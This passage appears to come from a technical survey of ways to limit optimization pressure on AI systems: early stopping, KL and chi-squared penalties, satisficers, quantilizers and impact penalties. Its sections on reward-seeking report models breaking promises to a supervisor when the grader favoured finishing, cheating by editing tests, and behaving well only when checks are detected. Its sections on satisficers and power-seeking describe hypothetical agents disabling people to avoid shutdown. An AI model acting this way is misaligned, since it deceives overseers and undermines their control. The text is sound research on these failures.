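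This evidence stays useful only while training doesn't optimize against it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that works early in training may later stop detecting hacking if its outputs feed into the reward, because training then favours hacks the monitor misses. They propose confining what the model learns from detected hacks to a separate set of parameters and deleting those parameters after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also removed some hacks that the monitors had missed.

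Keeping a check out of the reward doesn't fully protect it from optimization. An engineer who saves 20 versions of a model during training and releases the one that does best on the check is doing best-of-20 selection, with the check as the proxy. This selection is mild, but it is a reason to keep another test that plays no part in the choice.

### KL penalties

Instead of choosing when to stop, engineers can make it costly for the model to change. The usual method adds a KL penalty to the training objective, so that the model π maximizes

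$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,Q),$$

where r is the proxy score, Q is the base distribution (typically the model before reinforcement learning) and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that solves this exactly is softmax selection with β as the temperature, so it is just as sensitive to the scale of the scores.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score at that divergence didn't measurably improve. In their experiments the penalty acted much like stopping early. Miao and colleagues argue that the KL penalty restricts the model too much. It applies to the probability of every token, so it discourages unusual wording even when the answer is good. Their alternative penalizes answers whose internal summaries lie far from the usual ones. Adding it to their reward model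 raised win rates, as judged by GPT-4. The benefit presumably depends on the summaries capturing everything that matters, since the model can now change its wording without penalty.

For rare disasters, a KL penalty can be too weak even when it successfully keeps the divergence low. Best-of-100 has a KL divergence of at most 3.6 nats, and in the ten-thousand-plan example it leads to disaster about 1% of the time. Suppose we allow any policy with a divergence of up to 3.6 nats. Raising the probability of the disaster from p to q, while keeping the other plans equally likely, costs

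$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

nats. With p at 1 in 10,000, this reaches 3.6 nats when q is about 47%. The calculation isn't contrived, because a KL-penalized optimizer would choose exactly this policy. The disaster scores 10 points more than every other plan, and at β = 1.1 the best solution to the penalized objective gives it a 47% chance.

The bounds differ because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio. Making the disaster 4,700 times as likely gives it a log ratio of only 8.5 nats, which enters the average only when the disaster happens, in fewer than half of cases. Best-of-100 can't raise the disaster's probability that much, since it can make no output more than 100 times as likely.

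The chi-squared divergence is a compromise between the two. It is the average density ratio minus one, with the average taken over the outputs that the optimized system produces:

$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2}{Q(x)}-1.$$

Chi-squared divergence counts a huge density ratio in full, so making a very rare output common greatly increases it. For best-of-100, the divergence is at most about 49. The table gives the highest chance of disaster that each kind of limit allows when set to the largest value best-of-100 can reach.

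| Limit | Disaster with base probability 1 in 10,000 | Disaster with base probability 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio at most 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| Chi-squared divergence at most 49 | 7% | 0.7% |
| KL divergence at most 3.6 nats | 47% | 31% |

Making the disaster a hundred times rarer in the starting model reduces its worst-case probability after training a hundredfold under the density-ratio limit and tenfold under the chi-squared limit, but hardly at all under the KL limit. A KL limit of this size therefore gives little protection even if the developer has made dangerous behaviour rare in the starting model.

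### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved that if the proxy's errors have a heavy tail, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while their true quality is no better than the base model's.

Suppose the chance that the proxy score's error exceeds t is 1/t³. A policy could copy the base model 99% of the time and otherwise pick an output whose error exceeds 1,000. This raises its average proxy score by about 15 points, with a KL divergence from the base model of at most 0.21 nats. If it instead picks outputs with errors above a million, and does so only 0.1% of the time, the average rises by about 1,500 points, a hundred times as much, while the limit on the divergence falls to 0.04 nats. Both policies match the base model at least 99% of the time, so users would see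 almost no improvement.

With light-tailed errors, such as those that follow a bell curve, very large errors are so rare that a policy loses more than it gains by seeking them out. If the errors are also independent of true quality, loosening the KL penalty raises the optimal policy's true quality as well as its reward. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring outputs in several open reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails. They warned that later sources of reward might behave differently. For example, a reward based on profit or the number of views could plausibly have a heavy tail.

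Catastrophic Goodhart describes wasted optimization, and despite the name, the resulting model isn't necessarily dangerous. That depends on what the outputs with enormous errors in their proxy scores do. The theorem matters for safety because it shows that a tiny KL divergence is no evidence that the proxy score is still meaningful.

### Chi-squared penalties

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan showed in *Correlated Proxies* (2025) that a chi-squared penalty does give a guarantee about true reward. They assume that the proxy has a known correlation ρ with the true reward under the base policy. If we measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy, then

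$$\text{true gain}\;\geq\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The square root is the largest gain that could come from the proxy's errors alone. With a correlation of 0.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, errors can account for at most 0.44 standard deviations, so a proxy gain of 0.6 would guarantee a true gain of at least 0.18. If training raises the divergence to 4, errors could account for up to 0.87 standard deviations, and the same proxy gain would not guarantee any true gain. The heavy-tailed policies above fail this test because their chi-squared divergences are about 100,000 and a trillion, although their KL divergences look negligible.

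Laidlaw and colleagues also had the penalty compare how often the two policies visit each situation, instead of comparing the probabilities of their actions as a standard KL penalty does. This matters for agents because a small change in steering at every moment can take a car to a completely different place. Their penalty worked better than the standard one in their experiments, which included simulated traffic control and blood-glucose management.

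The guarantee still concerns the average true reward. A designer who wants it to cover rare disasters has to make sure the true reward counts them heavily enough, and has to know the correlation. Measuring a correlation on ordinary behaviour is much easier than listing everything that could go wrong. But a few thousand cases probably won't include a one-in-a-million disaster, so the measured correlation may be too high.

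### When the base model is an imitator

All these penalties rest on the assumption that staying near the base distribution is safe. A language model's base distribution is a prediction of what people would write, and Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and Russell argued in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (2024) that this makes KL limits unreliable for very capable agents.

The argument starts from a person everybody trusts. If an agent stayed close to this person's actual behaviour, it would never do anything the person would never do, because the KL penalty for such an action is infinite. But the agent stays close to a model that learned to imitate the person from a limited number of examples. In a situation unlike any of these examples, it is unclear what the person would do, so a sensible imitator gives some probability to many different actions, including ones the person would always refuse.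 The penalty for those actions is therefore finite and may be small.

If the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a course of action that the person would never take, an agent that always takes it incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats. Over a 1,000-token answer, this is less than 0.01 nats per token, which could easily be mistaken for an ordinary change of style. A capable agent could also deliberately create unfamiliar situations, where the imitator is least certain and the penalty constrains the agent least. Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealized Bayesian imitator. They also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found signs that the effect may matter in practice, although they considered the systems of the time too weak to show the full failure.

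The paper proposes a more cautious imitator that allows an action only if every plausible model of the person gives it a reasonable probability, and asks for help otherwise. The paper's slogan for this is "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The idea remains theoretical, partly because nobody knows how to maintain the full set of plausible models for a system as large as a language model.

Replacing KL divergence with a stricter measure of distance doesn't solve this problem, because the base distribution is still wrong about the dangerous cases. The imitator gives the forbidden action a probability of 0.1%, while the real person gives it zero, so a density-ratio limit of 100 would let the agent take that action up to 10% of the time.

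### Whether less training gives safer motives

Stopping early could also affect what a model learns to pursue. A model that writes honest reports may do so because its developers want honesty, or because it expects honesty to score well. Both kinds of model get the same reward as long as the scoring is good, but they may behave very differently when it is flawed or absent.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second tendency reward-seeking. The team measured it in four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set of documents, the grader (the automatic process that scores answers during training) gave higher scores to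 one style of Python code, while users preferred another. A second set swapped the two styles. The more closely a model's code followed the style the grader supposedly scored higher, the more reward-seeking the model was.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less over the run.

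The researchers then used documents about honesty. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set reversed these roles. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of the model | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
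|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late model's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same widening gap. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account, gives an example. A late version of the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of text mentioned a grader that rewards even numbers.

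These results give some support to stopping early, but the early model wasn't honest either. It broke its promise in at least 24% of cases under both sets of documents. The late model broke its promise less often than that when honesty seemed to be rewarded, so an engineer who looked only at tests of that kind would have preferred it. Reward-seeking therefore also weakens the independent checks that early stopping relies on, because a model that detects a check may behave well during it.

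All of this comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had needed many attempts to write documents that reliably changed a model's behaviour. Olmo's training may also have been too different from o3's, or too limited, to produce reward-seeking.

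The quality of the reward seems to matter, not just the amount of training. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on programming tasks, where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. This training raised the average gap in favour of the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5. So a short run with an easily fooled grader could do more damage than a long run with a good one.

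A model can become more reward-seeking even if no reward mentions it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in how common a trait is after one round of selection as

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w},$$

where z is 1 if an attempt shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and w is the attempt's success. Imagine that 10% of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and that these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If each round of training simply reweights attempts by their success, the share rises to 11.8% after one round, about 41% after ten and about 81% after twenty. Stopping after ten rounds would halve the final share in this simplified case, but it would still leave the trait four times as common as at the start.

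Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common and tests it across reinforcement learning setups.

Varied training may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because a trick that works in one environment earns reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in every environment. The hypothesis is based on a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even when it starts very rare.

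If this is right, a limit on training steps leaves out an important variable, since two runs of the same length could produce quite different motives. Reducing variety would also have a drawback, because developers normally add varied examples to stop a model from relying on a proxy that works only in familiar situations. But the same examples may teach it to look for the grader.

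## Settling for good enough: satisficers and quantilizers

Early stopping and KL penalties restrain a system that still aims for the highest score it can get. A designer could instead have the system accept anything good enough. Herbert Simon described human decisions this way in 1956 and called the approach satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". Someone selling a house, for example, might set a minimum price and accept the first offer that meets it.

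Satisficing is a weaker safety measure than it sounds, because it doesn't specify which good-enough option the agent will take. Quantilizers choose at random in a particular way, which gives them a guarantee that satisficers lack.

### Capped scores and thresholds

People use the word "satisficer" for two different designs. One maximizes the expected value of a capped score, which stops rising once the outcome is good enough. The other accepts any option whose expected score reaches a threshold.

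The system that paints cars pink has a capped score, so it gets no reward for cars beyond the cap. But extra cars make it more certain that it has reached the cap, which raises its expected score, so it still converts all reachable matter into cars.

An agent with a threshold has no such reason to continue. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes one that needs an expected total of nine paperclips. It meets that threshold once it is 90% sure it has made ten, and it doesn't keep recounting them. But a reader pointed out that this agent would also accept the absurd gamble in the third row below.

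| Plan | Expected paperclips | Expected score if capped at 9 | Passes a threshold of 9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten paperclips, 90% likely | 9 | 8.1 | Yes |
| Ten paperclips, 99.99% likely | 9.999 | 8.9991 | Yes |
| 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, with a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 10 | Almost 0 | Yes |
| Eight paperclips for certain | 8 | 8 | No |

The agent with the capped score takes the second plan, regardless of the plan's effects on the rest of the world. The agent with the threshold may take any of the first three. A threshold therefore allows extreme plans without requiring them, and the agent's behaviour depends on how it chooses among the plans that meet it.

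Suppose the agent chooses at random among the plans that pass the threshold, in proportion to the base distribution. In the ten-thousand-plan example, if the threshold is at or below the harmless plans' score, all 10,000 plans pass and the chance of disaster stays at 1 in 10,000. If the threshold is slightly higher, only the disaster passes and the agent is certain to choose it. A designer who doesn't know the scores in advance can't tell which result a given threshold will produce.

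### Whether a satisficer would create a maximizer

Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer can easily meet its threshold by turning itself into a maximizer. If U is the agent's utility (the score it gives to an outcome), then

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{some agent maximizes } U]\;\geq\;\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{some agent satisfices } U].$$

This holds because a maximizer takes the option with the highest expected utility at every decision, while a satisficer sometimes takes a lesser one. So if a satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, it can also meet the threshold by creating a maximizer and having it carry out the plan. For an agent that can edit its own code, that may be easier than working out a complicated plan. Armstrong allows one exception, where other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers.

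Several readers objected that a satisficer with good enough prospects has no reason to rewrite itself. One of them supplied a case where it does. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer she will accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5, below her threshold. As a maximizer she would refuse the nine and her expected total would be exactly 9, so rewriting herself as a maximizer is the only option that meets her threshold.

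This example depends on Sally choosing one move at a time. A satisficer that chose a strategy for the whole game could plan to refuse the nine paperclips and would not need to rewrite itself. But it would be doing what a maximizer does, so the example still shows that satisficing can require maximizing when the threshold is hard to reach.

The rule is also hard to patch. If an agent were required to keep its expected utility from falling below the threshold once it reached it, the agent might then blind itself or switch itself off, because new information could only put the requirement at risk. A ban on self-modification would leave the agent free to build a separate machine that gathers resources, and that machine might continue after the agent was satisfied.

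Armstrong concludes that, without a very well-written ban on such strategies, we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers. This conclusion is stronger than the inequality supports. The inequality shows that creating a maximizer would pass the threshold, but many ordinary plans would also pass a modest threshold. The agent's choice depends on the order in which it considers plans. If it considers simple plans first, and "write a program that maximizes U" is simple for it, there is reason to worry that it will create a maximizer.

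### Aspirations with an upper limit

Armstrong's argument works only if a higher expected total is always acceptable. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) instead give the agent an aspiration, which is a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of one or more quantities. For example, the instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of oranges and apples and for at most €1 each, is an aspiration about the number of oranges, the number of apples and the money spent. If the acceptable values for a quantity all fall below its highest achievable total, an agent that hands its task to a maximizer of that quantity will overshoot.

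The algorithm needs a complete model of the task, including the possible states, the available actions and the probability of each result. It works backwards from the end of the task to find which expected totals are achievable from each state and after each action. Then it moves forward one step at a time, always keeping the aspiration achievable.

Suppose the agent has to make the expected total of a single quantity equal 5, and it freely picks an action that can only lead to expected totals between 6 and 10. It gives this action the nearest achievable aspiration, 6. To compensate, it picks a second action that can only lead to expected totals between 0 and 3, and gives that one an aspiration of 3. It then takes the first action with probability ⅔ and the second with probability ⅓, so the expected total is 5. After acting, the agent sees which state it has reached, sets a new aspiration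 for the rest of the task and repeats the process.

Dima and colleagues proved that the expected totals always end up in the chosen range if the aspiration was achievable at the start and the model of the task is correct. The geometry is harder with several quantities, but the computation per task still grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the model.

Because many policies can hit the target, the agent can choose among actions based on their safety. Dima and colleagues propose "disordering potential" as one criterion, which measures how unpredictable the future would become if the agent tried to make it as unpredictable as possible. Avoiding states with high disordering potential keeps the agent out of positions where an internal fault could cause chaos. Another criterion is the KL divergence from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people. Dima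 and colleagues use these measures to weight a random choice, and advise against minimizing any of them because that would be one more optimization of an imperfect score.

However, the guarantee only concerns the average. If the achievable totals run from 0 to 10, an agent that chooses between the lowest and the highest by coin toss also has an expected total of 5. So a range doesn't rule out creating a maximizer half the time and doing nothing useful otherwise. Dima and colleagues suggest preferring low-variance actions, which would count against such gambles, but this criterion is optional and not part of what they proved.

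A limited goal can also conflict with people's interests. An agent told to make exactly a trillion paperclips may expect people to switch it off before it finishes, and it could improve its chances by disabling them first. The designer can weaken this motive by asking for a probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent gains nothing from extra certainty. But if people are very likely to intervene, even a 70% chance of success may require overcoming them, so somebody still has to turn down tasks like this one, whatever rule the agent follows.

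### Power-seeking without maximization

A common argument about AI risk is that a capable maximizer would try to gain power, because staying active and controlling resources helps with almost any goal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) show that a similar tendency exists in agents that don't maximize.

Their introductory example is a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. A maximizer survives in the four cases where a fruit is worth 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. It always survives in the two cases where both are fruit, and it survives half the time in the other four. On average, it survives two thirds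 of the time, the same as the maximizer.

The general theorem concerns retargetable decision rules, which a change of goal can redirect from one kind of outcome to another. Suppose that the outcomes an agent can reach only by gaining power include n copies of the outcomes it can reach without power. Then, among all the ways of reassigning a utility function's values to different outcomes, at least n times as many make the rule favour the outcomes that require power as make it favour the others. Turner and Tadepalli proved this for maximizers, softmax selection, best-of-k selection with uniform draws, satisficers that choose at random and agents that minimize utility. It holds for any rule that depends only on the expected utility of the options.

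The result concerns agents that choose among outcomes, not among small movements. A Pac-Man who moves at random soon runs into a ghost, but one who picks a final state at random and steers towards it usually has to survive the first level. The paper compares this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a randomly chosen destination. The theorem therefore applies to agents competent enough to reach the outcomes they choose, which is why Turner and Tadepalli expect better training algorithms to be more retargetable.

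Researchers disagree about how much this theorem implies about real systems. It counts every reassignment of the utilities equally, while engineers choose goals they have some reason to think are sensible. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, examines several such results and argues that they don't establish the sort of convergence on power that arguments for existential risk need. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they haven't proved that anyone will build power-seeking AI. The theorem also doesn't cover aspiration-based agents that use safety criteria, because they don't choose by expected utility alone.

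Still, the theorem undermines the hope that lowering a satisficer's threshold will steer it away from plans that require power. A lower threshold makes more plans acceptable, but if most of the available outcomes require power, then most of the newly acceptable plans do too. To avoid this, an agent needs a way to judge which plans are ordinary that doesn't rely only on counting possibilities.

### The quantilizer and its guarantee

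A quantilizer gets that notion from the base distribution. In Jessica Taylor's definition, it ranks all outputs by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution and picks from that fraction at random. With q at 10%, it behaves like a person on a day that ranks in their best 10%, as judged by the proxy. At q = 100% it follows the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximizer over all the outputs the base distribution allows.

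Let Q(x) be the probability of output x under the base distribution. The quantilizer's probabilities are

$$P_q(x)=\begin{cases}Q(x)/q & \text{if } x \text{ is in the top fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the cut-off falls in the middle of an output's probability, that output gets whatever probability is left over, which is always less than Q(x)/q. So no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now let c(x) be the hidden cost of each output, meaning any harm that the proxy ignores, and assume that it is never negative. Then

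$$\mathbb{E}_{P_q}[c]=\sum_x P_q(x)\,c(x)\;\leq\;\sum_x \frac{Q(x)}{q}\,c(x)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_Q[c].$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm under the base distribution, even if nobody knows how harmful each output is. But if some outputs had large hidden benefits, which count as negative harm, the quantilizer might discard them and exceed the bound.

In the ten-thousand-plan example with q = 1%, the top fraction contains 100 plans, one of which is the disaster. The chance of disaster is 1%, which is a hundred times the base rate and the most the bound allows. With q = 10%, the chance is 0.1%. Best-of-100 has nearly the same risk as the 1% quantilizer, since best-of-n can raise the chance of disaster by at most a factor of n.

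The quantilizer is also optimal in a worst-case sense. Suppose a designer knows only that the base distribution's expected cost is at most k. For any selection rule, let t be the largest factor by which it raises an output's probability. If the base distribution's expected cost were k and came entirely from that output, the rule's expected cost would be t times k. The designer can therefore guarantee a low expected cost only by keeping t small. Under a fixed limit t, the rule with the highest expected proxy score multiplies the probabilities of the top-ranked outputs by t until they sum to 1, which makes it a quantilizer with q = 1/t.

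This argument also reveals a flaw in some obvious alternatives. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers agents that maximize a weighted sum of the proxy and a score for resembling human behaviour. Such an agent usually settles on a single best action. If actions vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel, any single action has a base probability of zero, so the factor t is infinite and there is no bound on the cost.

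MIRI presents quantilizers as an answer to the worry that satisficers create maximizers. A satisficer might create a maximizer because that is a good way to satisfice, but a quantilizer is unlikely to do so if people hardly ever do. If the base distribution gives creating a maximizer a probability of one in a million, a 1% quantilizer does it with a probability of at most one in 10,000. This is a much stronger guarantee than we can get from a satisficer, though it doesn't eliminate the risk.

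### When quantilizing beats imitation and maximization

Which strategy is best in the worst case depends on which cases are possible. Carey splits the true value of an action into the proxy score and a hidden part, and asks which strategy has the best guarantee when the designer knows only that human demonstrations have an average hidden value of at least −k. This bound reflects the expectation that a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions will at least demonstrate it adequately.

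| What the hidden part can do | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Cause unlimited harm, but only limited benefit | Quantilizing |
| Cause limited harm, but unlimited benefit | Either imitating or maximizing |
| Cause unlimited harm and unlimited benefit | Imitating |

Quantilizing loses its guarantee in the last case because the demonstrations may be acceptable on average only because of a few enormous hidden benefits. A doctor's routine might include one check that saves a life every few years. If the proxy doesn't measure the check's benefit, a quantilizer may drop it and keep the rest. When the possible harm is limited, a maximizer can't lose more than a fixed amount, so there is little reason to quantilize instead.

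The favourable case is more realistic for some tasks than for others. For a narrow job such as sorting parcels, it is reasonable to assume that no action brings a huge benefit that the proxy misses. For an agent with broad influence over the world, both very good and very bad hidden effects seem possible, so only imitation has a guarantee.

Carey tested quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately poor proxies, using 901, 3,835 and 380 human demonstrations. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to copy only the demonstrations with the highest proxy scores.

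| Task | Proxy | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | Position to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill and ignored the finish line | Somewhat worse |
| Make a simulated robot hop forward | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 1%, otherwise similar |
| Play video pinball without trapping the ball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

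The quantilizers did better than the maximizer on all three tasks, but better than plain imitation on only one. That is a modest result, since imitation is simpler and has a stronger guarantee. The theory also didn't predict this pattern, since the clear success was with the hopping robot and only pinball meets the conditions for the quantilizer's guarantee.

A shortage of data may explain part of this. The top 1% of the robot demonstrations is about 38 examples, while the top 1% of the pinball demonstrations is about four. A network that learns from four games will copy them badly, whatever the theory says about an exact quantilizer. Carey also notes that the guarantee doesn't cover such copying errors. With five training runs per setting and three simple games, the experiments show that quantilizing can help, but hardly how often it would. (The paper is also inconsistent about which values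 of q it used.)

### No principled way to choose q

A smaller q raises both the expected proxy score and the bound on hidden cost. In Carey's favourable case, with no hidden benefits, the guaranteed true value is the average proxy score of the top fraction minus k/q. The table applies this formula to made-up proxy scores and three possible values of k.

| q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed value if k = 0.01 | If k = 0.1 | If k = 1 |
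|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 4.99 | 4.9 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 8.9 | 8 | −1 |
| 1% | 12 | 11 | 2 | −88 |
| 0.1% | 14 | 4 | −86 | −986 |

The best q is 1% if k is 0.01, 10% if k is 0.1, and 100% (plain imitation) if k is 1. So the best q depends on the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour, which designers can't measure directly because hidden costs are by definition the ones they failed to write down.

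The guarantee is also pessimistic, and actual performance may be quite different. Performance may collapse when q drops below 5% in one situation, and be poor until q drops below 1% in another. A designer who can't tell these situations apart has no value of q that works in both. On some tasks, every high-scoring action is harmful, so a quantilizer with a small q does harm nearly every time, even though the bound still holds. That would mean that the harmful actions were reasonably common under the base distribution, or that q was far too small.

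A designer could set q, like the n in best-of-n, by measuring true quality on a sample of outputs. This works when mistakes are frequent and minor, but not for rare disasters, which the sample will almost certainly miss.

### Repeated choices

MIRI's announcement mentions that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The reason is that the factor of 1/q applies to each choice. If an agent quantilizes separately at each of T steps, a particular sequence of actions can become up to

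$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^{T}$$

times as likely as under the base distribution. With q = 0.1 and ten steps, that is ten billion.

A disaster might, for example, require ten specific actions in a row, each of which a person would take one time in ten. A person would complete the sequence by accident once in ten billion attempts. But if the proxy ranks the harmful action highest at every step, the quantilizer takes it every time and always causes the disaster. If a disaster needs only one bad action, the risk just adds up over the steps, as it does for best-of-n.

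The remedy is to quantilize once, over complete policies (a policy specifies what to do in every situation). The factor for the entire sequence is then 1/q, however many steps there are. Comparing all possible policies directly would take far too long, but *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm that finds a quantilizing policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The algorithm applies to finite Markov decision processes, which have a limited number of states and known probabilities for each action's results, and are much simpler than most real environments.

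Quantilizing over policies also leaves the agent little freedom to deviate from the base distribution. If it spread a total factor of 10 evenly over ten steps, it could make an action only 1.26 times as likely at each step, which is like discarding the worst fifth of the options each time. Over 1,000 steps, it could discard only about the worst 0.2% at each step. The agent can do better by deviating mainly at the few steps that matter most, but in a long task its behavior will still closely resemble the base distribution at nearly every step.

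### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantilizer is only as safe as its base distribution, and nobody can write down the distribution of safe human actions. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* discusses using a language model instead, prompted to describe how a good person would carry out the task. The model may answer as someone who wrongly believes they are good, or as a deceptive AI posing as a helpful biologist, since text about deceptive AIs exists.

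A smaller q makes such samples more likely to be selected if they score well. The 1/q bound still holds, but it is relative to what the model would produce, not what a trustworthy person would do. Cohen and colleagues found the same weakness in KL penalties, and it is worse if the base model has itself learned to search for plans. A reader of the post thought an unsafe training distribution was a more important problem than the statistical trade-off between power and safety.

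That trade-off is hard to avoid because the bound on disasters also applies to breakthroughs. If a correct solution to a difficult chemistry problem has a base probability of one in a billion, a 1% quantilizer finds it at most once in ten million attempts on average. A prompt that asks for an exceptionally capable person would raise that probability, but it would also raise the probability of actions that only such a person could carry out, including harmful ones.

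Quantilizing also takes a lot of computation for the optimization it provides. The simplest way to quantilize a language model is to draw about 1/q samples and keep a good one, so a q of 0.1% requires around 1,000 samples for only 10 bits of optimization in Yudkowsky's units. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that a developer would probably get more from a larger model. One reader suggested training a second model on the selected outputs, since that model would take little computation to run. If a developer did this repeatedly, using each new model as the next base distribution, the factors of 1/q would multiply, as they do across separate choices.

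### Quantilizers and short strategies

A more radical objection is that a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ is equivalent to a perfect maximizer limited to strategies of at most n bits. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ such strategies. If the base distribution gives each of them a fair share of probability, the best one falls within roughly the top 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q must choose it or something that scores at least as well.

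The comparison also works in reverse, because the maximizer could use a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies drawn from the base distribution. About one entry in 2ⁿ is good enough for the quantilizer, so the maximizer needs only about n bits to give the position of one. The two designs therefore score about equally well on the proxy, apart from a constant number of bits. Many safety researchers doubt that short output alone makes an AI safe, and on this view they should doubt quantilizers as well.

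But equal proxy scores don't imply equal risk, and the first half of the argument depends on the base distribution. Under a distribution over computer programs that favours short ones, "search for the plan with the highest score and carry it out" is fairly common because its program is short. A quantilizer could well pick it, so the objection holds there. Under a distribution based on what people do, a strategy can be short to describe and still extremely rare. Hardly anyone who has to paint a car starts by writing a program to maximize the number of pink cars, and a quantilizer can make that strategy at most 1/q times as common as it is among people.

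## Penalising side effects on the world

A quantilizer avoids extreme plans by staying close to a base distribution. An impact penalty instead leaves the search at full strength and changes the score it maximizes, so that a plan loses points for altering the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early list of research problems, presented such methods as a possible way to prevent, or at least bound, the incidental harm an agent could do.

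Most proposals have the form

$$\text{score}=\text{proxy}-\lambda\,d(s,b),$$

where s is the state of the world that the agent brings about, b is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures how far apart the two are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

In the ten-thousand-plan example, the disaster scores 10 points more than every other plan, so a maximizer avoids it only if λ times its extra measured impact exceeds 10. If the disaster's measured impact is 0.5 higher than that of the harmless plans, λ must exceed 20. The agent always causes the disaster at λ = 19 and never does at λ = 21. Best-of-100 and a 1% quantilizer leave a risk of about 1% whatever form the disaster takes, so a penalty can remove a risk that a process limit only reduces. But if the measure doesn't capture what is bad about the disaster, the extra impact is zero and the penalty can't prevent the disaster at any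 λ.

### Why it helps to leave other things alone

Impact penalties make most sense when the proxy omits things that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and several valuable attributes, only some of which the proxy includes. Because resources are limited, raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Under fairly broad conditions, an agent that keeps optimizing such a proxy eventually leaves people worse off than before it started. The loss is unbounded if the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

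Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only the first two. Total value is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The table uses this setup with made-up starting values of 3 for each attribute in the proxy and 6 for each omitted one, and assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

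| | Revenue and engagement (the proxy) | Diversity and well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Moderate optimization | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Full optimization | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Full optimization with diversity and well-being held fixed | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |

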